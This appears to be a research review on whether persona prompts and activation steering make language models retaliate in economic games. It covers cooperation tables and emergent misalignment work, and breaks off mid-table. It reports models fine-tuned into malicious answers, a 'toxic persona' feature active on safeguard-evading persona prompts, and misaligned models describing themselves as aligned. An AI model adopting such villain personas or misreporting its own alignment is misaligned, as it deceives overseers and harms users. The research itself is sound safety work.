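The competitive player pays for both fines because each one improves its lead by 2 points. The persona experiments below did not include fines, so they can at best show whether a persona raises the retaliation score.

### Role prompts and one-line instructions

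In an early experiment, *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 different roles in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to a summary by Pal and colleagues, there were fifteen roles, three in each of five groups: altruistic, cooperative, selfish, competitive and control. One selfish role began, "You are a shrewd businessperson who excels at identifying opportunities for personal profit". A cooperative one was "a community organizer who believes in the power of collective action".

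The prompt presented the game as a deal between investment partners and showed only the previous round. GPT-3.5 played against four strategies: always cooperate, always defect and two versions of tit-for-tat, one of which opened with a defection. It played each role under 30 combinations of other details, such as the labels for the moves and the partner's pronouns.

GPT-3.5 cooperated most in the altruistic roles, followed by the cooperative, control, selfish and competitive ones. It could evidently turn a character description into roughly suitable play. But the signs of reciprocity that Phelps and Russell report came from the altruistic and cooperative roles. This makes sense, because a player must be cooperating before it can stop.

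The roles also mixed motives. Phelps and Russell classed the ruthless equities trader as competitive, but the trader both prioritises personal gain and "thrives on the thrill of outsmarting others". Either motive could explain a drop in cooperation under that role.

Pal and colleagues' nine added sentences separate the motives better, although most of them are goal instructions and not personas. The table gives the named strategy closest to each model's answers for eight of them. (The ninth, about the other player's welfare, had much the same effect as the one about fairness.)

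| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maximize your own number of points" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger |
| "Think about winning" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
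| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |
| "Play like a pro" | Win-stay, lose-shift | Little change | Little change | Little change | Grim trigger |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | Forgiver | Nearly always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
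| "Be a saint" | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

Under the neutral prompt, four of the models had a retaliation score of 100 and Llama had 74. The instruction to exploit, the harshest prompt, lowered all five scores to about zero because the models defected against everybody, although GPT-5 and Llama were less consistent in their opening moves. "Be a saint", the kindest prompt, also lowered four of the scores to zero, because those models cooperated with everybody.

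Four models already had the maximum score, so no persona could have made them more retaliatory on this test. Only Llama's score could rise, and it seems to have done so under almost every added sentence. Even "Be a saint" moved Llama to something like Forgiver, which always defects after it cooperates and its partner defects. Llama had also stopped forgiving when the prompt merely stated the chance of the game ending. A higher score after adding a sentence is therefore poor evidence of how Llama interprets that sentence.

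Only GPT-5 behaved clearly differently with a selfish aim than with a competitive one. It still cooperated after mutual cooperation when told to maximise its own points, but always defected when told to get more points than the other player. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o almost always defected in both cases.

Those three models lost points by always defecting, which is how people expect a selfish character to play. Two players who always defect earn 1 point a round, whereas two copies of the same model under the neutral prompt would have earned 3. The instruction to maximise their reward added very little, because the neutral prompt already told them that their reward was their total number of points.

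Pal and colleagues also describe an experiment by Willis and co-workers, who asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies with an aggressive, neutral or cooperative attitude. The models turned these into computer programs, which competed in tournaments where successful attitudes spread. Aggressive programs were usually at a disadvantage. The neutral and cooperative prompts produced similar play, which could mean that the models tend to cooperate anyway or that they can't distinguish the two attitudes.

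### Selfish models that cooperate more

Personas can also have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had copies of five models play ten-round games after reading either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The prompt presented the game as a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise. Each player got 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 0 and the other got 10.

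The researchers also multiplied all the penalties by the same number, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't change which move is better. The next table shows how many percentage points more often each model cooperated under the cooperative persona than under the selfish one. A negative number means that the model cooperated more under the selfish persona.

| Model | All penalties 1 or less | Larger penalties |
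|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |

Qwen cooperated 80% of the time when told it was selfish and 7% when told it was cooperative. Grok also cooperated more when told it was selfish, though the difference was smaller, and both models showed this pattern at every scale. A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, cooperated more when told it was cooperative, as expected, at both small and large penalties.

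Han and colleagues suggest that the story is ambiguous. In a police interview, a "cooperative" suspect may be one who helps the police by betraying the other suspect. A model that interprets the persona this way is following it faithfully, but the researchers count its answer as defection. They could test this explanation by replacing "cooperative" with "loyal to your partner".

A mistake in the prompts could also have contributed. The Arabic and Chinese versions describe the numbers as penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward. A selfish player trying to get the largest number would cooperate, because cooperating gives 10 instead of 6 against a defector and 2 instead of 0 against a cooperator.

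This can't explain all of Qwen's reversal. Even if selfish Qwen cooperated every time in those two languages and cooperative Qwen never did, selfish Qwen must have cooperated about 66% of the time in English, French and Vietnamese, and cooperative Qwen 12%, to produce the overall averages. The reversal in those three languages was therefore at least 54 points.

The ambiguous story doesn't explain the results for Claude and Gemini as easily, because they reversed only when the penalties were tiny, while the story was the same at every scale. The story and the persona may influence the models more when the numbers look negligible, or the models may handle small decimals differently. In a check on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, printing an extra decimal place changed cooperation by about 1 point, while making the penalties ten times larger changed it by about 10 points, so the number of digits alone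 doesn't seem to explain the reversal.

Every player in this experiment had one of the two personas, so there is no baseline to show which of them changed a model's play. Han and colleagues report a version of the retaliation score, averaged over the model's own last move. It was 24 points for Claude, 19 for Grok, 17 for Gemini 3.5, 14 for GPT-5.4 Nano and −10 for Qwen. These scores combine both personas, so they can't show whether calling a model selfish made it more retaliatory.

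Combining the personas also complicates the paper's finding that models responded more to their own last move than to their partner's. If a model always cooperates under one persona and always defects under another, its last move shows which persona it has. In the combined data, its last move will then seem to determine its next one, even if no earlier move affects its choices. Qwen, whose behavior differed most between personas, also had the strongest apparent tendency to repeat its last move.

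### A vengeful character in Split or Steal

Among these experiments, only *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) explicitly tested a vengeful persona, and the test was small. Phelps and Russell had no vengeful role, Pal and colleagues and Han and colleagues didn't tell a model to take revenge, and Shapira and colleagues' personas were selfish, emotional and fair-minded. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues wrote twenty Portuguese characters, including Hugo Campos, a 27-year-old security guard at a Lisbon bar. His description says that he had a hard upbringing, won't let people take advantage of him, and retaliates without hesitation if he feels betrayed.

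Other personas include Pedro, a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit, and Marta, an athlete who wants to stay ahead. The prompt included the instruction "Decide based on who you are, not what seems fair."

Split or Steal has the same payoffs as the usual prisoner's dilemma, with splitting as cooperation and stealing as defection. Four small open-weight models played each character in 15-round games at two temperature settings. Their partner was always GPT-4.1 mini, which had no assigned character. In each round, both players sent a message in Portuguese and then chose to split or steal.

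Both players split in about 74% of rounds. Leon and colleagues sorted the characters into five groups by personality traits and mainly compared the groups. We can learn little about vengeful or competitive characters from the groups' cooperation rates, because the groups mix them with very different characters. Hugo is in the "reactive" group with a shy student who avoids conflict and an anxious researcher who fears hurting people. Marta is in the "principled" group with a schoolteacher who always keeps her word.

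The evidence on Hugo would be limited in any case, because he appeared in only eight games, one for each of four models at two temperatures. Half of these used Phi-4 or Ministral 3B, which split in every round of most of their games whoever they were playing. GPT-4.1 mini stole in at most about 26% of rounds overall, so at that rate Hugo's eight games would contain no more than about 30 rounds that followed a theft.

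The software that classified strategies measured retaliation as the share of the partner's thefts that the player answered by stealing. But it didn't subtract how often the player stole after the partner had split. A character who steals 90% of the time at random would score 90% on this measure and zero on the one used in this report. Leon and colleagues have published the game records, so anyone could calculate the corrected score for Hugo.

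Leon and colleagues also had a language model label what the players talked about. Talk of vengeance was most common around rounds in which both players stole, and reportedly spiked when a player felt exploited. Players who exploited their partner talked more about money or practical matters, which looks more like greed than revenge.

It is unclear whether the talk of vengeance or the thefts came first, because the players spoke before they chose and the analysis matches each message to the outcome of the same round. If a player talked about vengeance and then split while its partner stole, its message came before that theft. The player may have been reacting to an earlier theft, or its threat may have prompted GPT-4.1 mini to steal. Comparing the messages just before a player's first loss with those just after it would show which came first.

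The labelling model also had to divide 100% among friendship, money, life experiences, vengeance and forgiveness, with no category for small talk or the game itself. It might therefore have labelled a message about distrust as vengeance because no other category fitted. Even accurate labels would show only how a character talks. A model playing Hugo has just read that he retaliates, so it could repeat this in its messages without stealing more often.

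### When wording passes for character

Adding a persona also lengthens the prompt and puts new words before the rules. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, Nakajima (2026) found a case in which these changes may have mattered more than the persona's character.

GPT-4.1 played a one-round prisoner's dilemma with the labels swapped, so that "Cooperate" named the move that always earns more and "Defect" named the other. Without a persona, it chose "Defect" in all 40 decisions, although this earned it fewer points. It may have been responding to the word or to the textbook lesson that defecting is the rational choice in this game.

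Nakajima then added a sentence describing one of sixteen people, who were each younger or older, agreeable or competitive, patient or impulsive, and cautious or risk-seeking. Each of the sixteen descriptions reversed GPT-4.1's choice.

Competitive and agreeable personas had the same effect on GPT-4.1, so the result doesn't show that a competitive character made the model pay attention to the payoffs. The swapped labels put the word "Cooperate" on the move that earned more points, so the model might have chosen that move for its label when given an agreeable persona and for its points when given a competitive one. Or any extra sentence might have disrupted the model's habit of answering "Defect". Nakajima didn't test a meaningless sentence of the same length, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

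The content of the personas did matter elsewhere. In the first round of a repeated game, the eight personas with mostly cooperative traits cooperated 62% to 87% of the time, depending on the version of the prompt, while the other eight cooperated 8% to 18% of the time. All sixteen had an added sentence, so simply adding one can't explain the gap. However, first-round moves can't be retaliation, and the personas also differed in name, exact age and occupation.

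Changing one sentence in the rules had an even larger effect than this gap. Without any persona, GPT-4.1 never cooperated in the first round when the sentence gave a certain chance that the session "continues with another round". After Nakajima changed this wording to "goes on for one more round" and moved the sentence elsewhere in the prompt, GPT-4.1 cooperated in 37 of 40 decisions. The test doesn't show whether the new wording or the new position made the difference.

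The layout of a persona can matter just as much. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same strategic, payoff-maximising player as a paragraph, a bullet list and a table. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time over ten rounds when given the paragraph and 23.0% when given the bullet list. The largest difference in cooperation between any two formats was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

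Switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed programs, but by 75 points when it played itself. When both copies are a little more inclined to defect, each also has more defections to respond to. The effect was also larger in self-play for Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, an earlier paper from the same team (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reports GPT-5.2's scores against a program that always cooperates. GPT-5.2 earned 2 points a round more after reading the table than after reading the paragraph. Against this program, defecting earns 5 points a round and cooperating earns 3, so 2 points is the largest difference possible. GPT-5.2 must therefore have defected in essentially every round after reading the table and cooperated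 in every round after reading the paragraph. By the same arithmetic, it cooperated in about 73% of rounds after reading the bullet list.

Only the table produced fully selfish play, which should include exploiting a partner that never retaliates. If a study described a forgiving character in a paragraph and a vengeful one in a table, the difference in their behaviour could therefore come entirely from the format. Other changes to the prompt had smaller effects when GPT-5.2 played against itself. Redescribing the game changed cooperation by up to 19 points, and changing the layout of the history changed it by up to 6.

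### Controls for persona experiments

Unless researchers steer a model's internal activations, they can give it a persona only through text. The length, layout and vocabulary of that text may also affect retaliation, and a few easy-to-run controls would show how much.

One control is a neutral description of the same length, in the same place and layout. Hugo's could keep his name, age, city and job but replace his hard upbringing and retaliation with his bus route and favourite food. In an invented example, a model with no persona defects after 60% of its partner's defections and 10% of its partner's cooperative moves, so its retaliation score is the difference, 50. The rates are 75% and 20% with the neutral description, and 95% and 15% with the vengeful persona, which gives scores of 55 and 80. The vengeful persona therefore raises the score by 30 points, but 5 of those come from adding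 any description.

Rewording the persona is equally important. Hugo's description names the behaviour the experiment is meant to detect, so a model could retaliate simply because it is following the prompt. Other versions could say that Hugo never forgets a slight, or describe an old quarrel, and leave the model to infer how such a person would play. Several versions are necessary because a single adjective can mean the opposite of what the experimenter intended, as "cooperative" did for the suspects in Han and colleagues' experiment.

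Researchers should also swap the labels of the moves, which neither Pal and colleagues nor Han and colleagues did. The labels "Split" and "Steal" plausibly favour some personas over others, because a character described as honest has a reason to avoid a move called "Steal" whatever its payoff. Neutral labels, each standing for cooperation in half the games, would remove this problem.

Testing many personas makes false positives more likely. One of Nakajima's sixteen personas seemed to make GPT-4.1 respond sensibly to the expected length of the game, cooperating in 33% of first rounds when the game had a 10% chance of continuing and 75% when it had a 90% chance. But with sixteen personas and two versions of the prompt, there were 32 chances to find such a result, and Nakajima no longer counts it as a finding after correcting for this. The strictest corrected test could not have confirmed any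 persona's effect, because each combination had only six games.

Running more games would make the estimate for each persona sentence more precise, but testing more sentences that describe the same character is the only way to show that the character matters and not one particular description of it. Nakajima's sixteen personas played 96 games in each condition. Games with the same persona mostly turned out alike, so by one estimate the 96 games carried about as much information as 17 or 18 independent games.

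The same reasoning applies to Phelps and Russell, who had 90 simulated participants in each group but only three role descriptions. Nakajima estimates that differences between personas account for about half to more than nine tenths of the variation, depending on the statistical assumptions. If the roles given to GPT-3.5 varied to a similar extent, each group of 90 provided about as much information as three to six independent participants. Leon and colleagues tested only one vengeful character, and having him play more rounds does not increase the number of personas sampled.

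## Deciding whether a persona releases a tendency latent from pretraining

Suppose a chat model rarely fines cheaters but does so readily when the prompt says it is a vengeful character named Hugo. The persona may have released a tendency from pretraining, or the model may only be acting out the character.

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose something close to the release account. In their view, models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) fits the acting account better, because it attributes a model's ability to follow persona prompts to instruction tuning.

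Both accounts are consistent with a model knowing from pretraining how vengeful people behave, since an actor playing Hugo needs that knowledge too. They differ on whether the model was inclined to retaliate before anyone described a vengeful character to it.

### What "latent" requires

To call retaliation latent, researchers would have to show that:

- the base model retaliates without a persona,
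- fine-tuning makes retaliation rare in the same situations, and
- a persona restores the same behaviour, without new training and by the same internal route.

"The same behaviour" includes details that the prompt doesn't mention, such as fining less when fining costs more. "The same internal route" means that the same internal activity leads both the base model and the tuned model with the persona to retaliate. If researchers block that activity and Hugo still retaliates, the tuned model must be producing retaliation in some other way.

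Fine-tuning may not make retaliation rare in the first place. In *Coopshift*, a longer record lowered cooperation more after post-training than before it, and most of the chat models that Affonso tested almost never cooperated right after a defection. Costly punishment could still be latent, because nobody has published a comparison of how often base and tuned versions of a model use it.

### How a persona could undo preference tuning

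In the earlier example of preference tuning, a penalty of 1 point with β at 0.5 cut the chance of retaliation from 60% to 17%. Tuning multiplies the odds of retaliation (the probability of retaliating divided by the probability of cooperating) by exp(−2), or about 0.135, so odds of 1.5 (60%) become 0.20 (17%).

Now suppose a vengeful persona raises the starting model's probability from 60% to 95%, or odds of 19. The same penalty reduces these odds to 2.57, or a probability of 72%. The persona therefore raises the tuned model's retaliation rate from 17% to 72%, although the model has learned nothing new.

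| Model | No persona | Vengeful persona | The persona multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 60% | 95% | 12.7 |
| After preference tuning | 17% | 72% | 12.7 |

Researchers can check the prediction in the last column without knowing the reward. If tuning only added a fixed penalty, the persona should multiply the odds of retaliation by the same factor before and after tuning.

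This assumes that adding a persona to the prompt doesn't change the reward, but it may. Raters who see a request to play a vengeful character might score retaliation 1 point above cooperation because it suits the role. Tuning would then raise the odds of retaliation from 19 to about 140, and the model would retaliate more than 99% of the time, partly because training had taught it to play roles. Raters might instead object more strongly to revenge when a prompt asks for it. If they scored retaliation 2 points below cooperation, the tuned model would retaliate only 26% of the time, even with the persona.

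The comparison also has to include the base model. Preference tuning usually starts from an SFT model, which may already have learned to act out characters, so equal multipliers before and after preference tuning wouldn't show that the behaviour comes from pretraining.

### Reading a decision layer by layer

Checking for a shared internal route requires looking inside the model, which Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did for cooperation in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They had four instruction-tuned models play 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. In the prompt, they named the game, called the model "a rational agent" and stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. When the models answered without reasoning first, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B cooperated in every round, while Llama 3 8B defected in nearly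 every round.

A language model passes text through layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into a prediction of the next word. The logit lens converts the output of earlier layers into word probabilities too, as if each were the last. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, "Defect" was more probable than "Cooperate" in the first 24. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose sharply to 95% near the end, before the final layer reduced it to 39%. In the two largest models, it also rose sharply in the late layers, but the final layer reduced it by less.

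The next table compares these readings with how the models played. The distance is 0 if both players always defect and 2 if both always cooperate.

| Model | Peak probability of "Cooperate" | Final probability | Distance, answering directly | Distance, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 39% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 82% | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97% | 59% | 2.00 | 0.29 |

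Lekeas and Stamatopoulos say that the models rank in the same order by final probability of cooperating as by how much they cooperate when they reason first. But on their scale, Llama 3 70B's distance of 0.00 means mutual defection, and they describe it as full cooperation. The model with the highest final probability of cooperating therefore cooperated least, which contradicts the claimed match. The lens readings agree somewhat better with how the models play when they answer directly, when only the 8B model defects. A reading taken before a model reasons may be a poor guide to what it does afterward.

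The readings contain more evidence about forgiveness than the paper uses. Each prompt contained an invented record of 5 to 24 rounds in which both players had kept defecting, so "Cooperate" would have been an attempt to start again. In a matching set of prompts, the model had defected in every round against a partner who always cooperated. Only the partner's moves differ between the two sets, which is the comparison a retaliation score needs. Llama 3 8B favoured "Defect" in all 100 prompts, so its top answer didn't depend on how the partner had behaved. Its probabilities might have, but the paper doesn't report them separately for the two sets.

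### A base model that leans towards cooperation

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also applied the logit lens to the base version of Llama 3 8B. The model's probability of cooperating passed 60% by layer 13 and peaked near 99% at layers 27 and 28, and the final layer didn't reduce it. They conclude that the cooperative tendency comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning restrains it.

This is the reverse of the simple release explanation, in which pretraining makes a model vengeful and tuning makes it gentle. If a vengeful persona made the tuned version of this model defect, it would not be restoring the base model's behavior in the same situation.

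The evidence comes from one small model and one way of describing the game, though, and the base model's readings came from an earlier set of prompts that the researchers have since replaced for their main results. "Cooperate" was also the first option listed. With neutral labels, the researchers found that the shape of the tuned model's readings depended on which label came first. They would therefore need to swap the order before treating the base model's answer as a cooperative tendency.

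### Steering the decision

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for a direction for cooperation, meaning a pattern of change in a layer's activity, by averaging the difference in activity between contrasting prompts. They then fixed how strongly Llama 3 8B's activity pointed in that direction, at one layer and one position in the text. Moving this setting from its lowest to its highest value steadily raised the probability of "Cooperate" from 0% to about 93%, and the model still wrote fluently.

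The direction clearly influences the decision, but it may not represent cooperation in general. The researchers tested it in the stag hunt, a game in which two players earn 4 points each for hunting a stag together, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and hunting hare is safer. Pushing the model in the "cooperative" direction moved it towards hunting hare, the less cooperative choice.

The direction was also hard to reproduce. Repeating the procedure on three new sets of prompts gave three directions that were nearly identical to one another but almost unrelated to the original. At the setting where the original raised cooperation to about 93%, the new ones gave cooperation rates between 8% and 51%. A study that compares how a base model and a tuned model come to retaliate would need to rule out this instability, since two directions could differ just because the prompts did.

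### Cooperation that depends on the words

The large models' steady cooperation depended on the names of the moves. The next table shows how often each model cooperated when it answered directly. For the middle column, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the game's name and the statement of its equilibrium, and rescaled the payoffs without changing which move is better. For the last column, they also replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square".

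| Model | Named game | Unnamed game, same words | Unnamed game, neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 100% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 89% | 47% |

When the labels were neutral, the late surge also disappeared from Llama 3 8B's readings, and the model tended to repeat whatever move filled the record. In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, the three larger models never cooperated more than 39% of the time on average.

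A persona could therefore change a model's play by changing how the model responds to the labels. A description full of betrayal and grudges might make the word "Defect" more likely whatever the partner had done. In a study that counted only defections, this would look like released retaliation, which is another reason to use neutral labels and to subtract how often the model defects against cooperators.

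### Large cooperators facing a defector

The larger models' cooperation also depended on their partner's. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired the larger models with one another, the models cooperated in every round. When any of them played Llama 3 8B, both players defected in almost every round. The reported distances of 0.07 to 0.09 imply that the larger model cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds on average.

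The tuned models withdrew cooperation with no persona beyond the phrase "rational agent", so they didn't need a fuller persona to release that ability. The pairings can't show whether they would have forgiven a partner that resumed cooperating, because their partner, Llama 3 8B, rarely did so.

### Forgiving words, unforgiving choices

Some researchers steer personas by changing a model's internal activity instead of its prompt. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had Qwen 2.5-7B answer 50 moral dilemmas under instructions that encouraged forgiveness and under instructions that discouraged it. They took the average difference in the model's activity between the two conditions as a direction for forgiveness, or "persona vector". They then added different amounts of this vector to the model's activity while it made decisions about a partner who had behaved badly.

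Adding the vector made the model's answers sound more forgiving in every game, according to ratings by GPT-4.1 mini. But the model's choices became less forgiving in the trust game, the costly punishment game and a game about choosing a partner.

In the trust game, the model could invest up to $100 with a partner who had previously kept everything. With a lot of the forgiveness vector added, it wrote about rebuilding confidence but recommended sending a cautious $30 or so. Without the vector, it tended to express sympathy for the partner's difficulties and dwell on the possible gains.

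In the costly punishment game, the partner had taken $15 more than their share, and the model could pay $5 to make them lose $15. Steering the model towards forgiveness made it choose this punishment more often, the opposite of the expected effect.

Steering with an altruism vector did change the model's choices, raising its average gift from $15 to $55 when it had $100 to share. Sun and Zhang built the forgiveness vector from answers to dilemmas, not from moves in games, so it may have captured a way of talking about broken trust.

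Subtracting the vector didn't reliably make the model vindictive either. It had little effect in some games and raised forgiveness ratings in some versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The unforgiving instructions used for contrast recommend accountability, boundaries and caution, so the opposite of this vector is closer to prudence than to revenge.

A study of latent retaliation has to score the moves a model makes. If researchers had judged this model only by what it said, they would have wrongly concluded that they had found and controlled its forgiveness.

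Sun and Zhang also found that instructions to be altruistic moved the model's internal activity along the altruism vector, so a prompt and a direct intervention can affect the same internal quantity. Selfish instructions left the activity roughly where it was with no instruction. A similar measurement could show whether a vengeful persona moves a tuned model's activity along a direction for retaliation taken from the base model.

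### Villainous personas and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best evidence that models carry harmful characters over from pretraining. Betley and co-workers discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activity into many features. They trained it on activity from the GPT-4o base model and applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature became more active after the fine-tuning. In web text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it is highly active on prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by giving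 it a persona.

Amplifying this "toxic persona" feature made the ordinary chat model give malicious answers, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. The same feature is active for villains in web text, for persona prompts and for the harmful behaviour itself, which is close to the shared mechanism we would expect if a persona releases a tendency latent from pretraining.

However, safety training hadn't been suppressing the character. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version. It hadn't been broadly malicious before the fine-tuning, so a character can be available to a model but rarely appear, even if nobody has trained the model to suppress it.

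Later work supports the idea that these characters exist before the harmful fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one. Nadaf used the difference in the model's internal activity to define a small set of directions. Blocking these directions during harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and blocking random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model's activity made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

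Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so part of the benefit may come from preventing it from learning much. Because Nadaf found the directions in an instruction-tuned model, they may come from instruction tuning rather than pretraining.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of persona features. The features that caused misalignment in four open-weight models were most active on stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Amplifying one of them in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

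Yet fine-tuning on the retrieved web documents didn't reliably make the models misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. Evidently the format or the machine-written phrasing mattered, not only the content. The documents were also a stand-in for the models' real pretraining data, which the developers haven't released.

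Other results make the persona explanation less secure:

- Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found no general misalignment direction that transferred between fine-tuned models, and argue that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona. A question drew more "evil" answers the closer it was, in the base model's activity, to the training data.
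- *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied what models read in pretraining, and all four models became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning, including one with extra text about well-behaved AI. The vulnerability therefore doesn't depend in any simple way on how much of that text a model has read.
- *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) separates a shift towards harmful characters from a breakdown in the model's ability to keep characters apart. Either could make a model nastier, but only the shift fits the idea of a released character.

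Fine-tuning, like Jiao and colleagues' experiment, involves new training, so it can create a tendency as well as reveal one. Amplifying an existing feature is a better analogy for a persona prompt because neither changes the model's weights.

### Whether any of these studies measured retaliation

Almost none of this research tests how a model treats someone who has wronged it. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions on topics such as health, quick money and what the model would do as ruler of the world. In one, the user asks how to teach a neighbour to stay off their lawn, which invites advice on revenge, but there is no matching question without the grievance. Vetter and colleagues used eight open-ended questions. Neither study gave the model a partner who cheats or cooperates.

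*Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It amplified a model's features linked to the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, then gave the model a questionnaire. The model's score for retaliating against a public insult rose from 2.00 to 3.40. Its score for reporting a colleague's mistake for personal advantage rose more, from 2.00 to 4.00, although the colleague had done nothing to the model. Amplifying the features therefore seems to have made the model more ruthless in general, not just more retaliatory. The questionnaire also can't show whether the model would accept a loss to retaliate.

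A model's description of itself is an especially poor measure here. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that some fine-tuned models often produced harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. Similarly, a model that retaliates might describe itself as forgiving.

### An "evil" direction that survives post-training

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether a tendency is latent from pretraining. They searched each of 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B for directions representing evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor.

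Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character in the third person ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and asked what Alex would do in situations such as finding a neighbour's wallet. The "evil" vector was the difference between the model's activity when it continued stories about an evil Alex and its activity when it continued stories about a harmless one. A usable vector appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining.

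Steering with vectors from the base model could still make the SFT, DPO and final versions more evil, so post-training had not erased the direction. Steering towards evil had a smaller effect after DPO, but not after SFT, which suggests that preference tuning caused most of the suppression. We would expect this pattern if a persona releases a tendency latent from pretraining.

Suppression here means that steering increased the trait less, which isn't quite the same as the trait becoming rarer in ordinary use. The result was also weaker in a second model, Apertus 8B, where evil vectors extracted during most of pretraining barely affected the finished chat model.

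An evil character also isn't necessarily vengeful. The researchers sorted the evil responses into four motives: using harm as a means to an end, attacking after a challenge, doing harm for a moral cause, and enjoying cruelty. Attacking after a challenge, the motive closest to retaliation, was rare at every checkpoint. This may be partly because situations such as finding a wallet give Alex nobody to retaliate against. Researchers could use the same method to find a vengeance vector if the situations involved some partners who had cheated Alex and others who hadn't.

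The experiment does provide evidence that personas can work without instruction tuning, because a base model could already continue a story about Alex in character. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) likewise separated personas within both the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 13B. The separation was somewhat clearer after tuning, with scores on a wealth-seeking test reaching 66.0% in the base model and 70.5% in the tuned one. Instruction tuning may therefore strengthen a role-playing ability that the model already gained in pretraining.

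### The decisive experiment

Teo has already run part of the experiment that would decide between the two accounts, using public goods games with base and instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models under neutral, cooperative and competitive framings. On average, neither the cooperative nor the competitive framing significantly changed opening contributions. The competitive framing made small models contribute more and large ones less, perhaps because only the large ones interpreted it correctly. But the games didn't test a vengeful character, and the main analysis averages the framing effect over base and tuned models. It would be more useful to compare how much the same wording changes a base model and its tuned version.

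A full test would give the base, SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints of one lineage the same personas and the same records of play. Each record would have two versions, identical except for whether the partner cheats or cooperates at the end. The model would then decide, in the last round, whether to give up 1 point to take 3 from the partner. Researchers would read the probability of each answer directly, giving the answers neutral labels and swapping the labels in half the prompts.

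Plain third-person text, like the stories about Alex, would work for all three checkpoints, because a base model can continue it. The tuned checkpoints should also get the usual chat format, since a model might predict that Hugo would take revenge but not take revenge itself when told that it is Hugo.

The experiment would run each checkpoint on the records with no persona, with a neutral description of the same length, and with several vengeful descriptions that never mention fines. Another description would give the character an invented rule, such as fining anyone whose last move matched his own. Hardly any pretraining text describes such a person, so a model that follows the rule must be getting it from the description.

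| Measurement | If the persona releases a latent tendency | If the model is acting |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without a persona | Fines cheaters much more than cooperators | May show no such difference |
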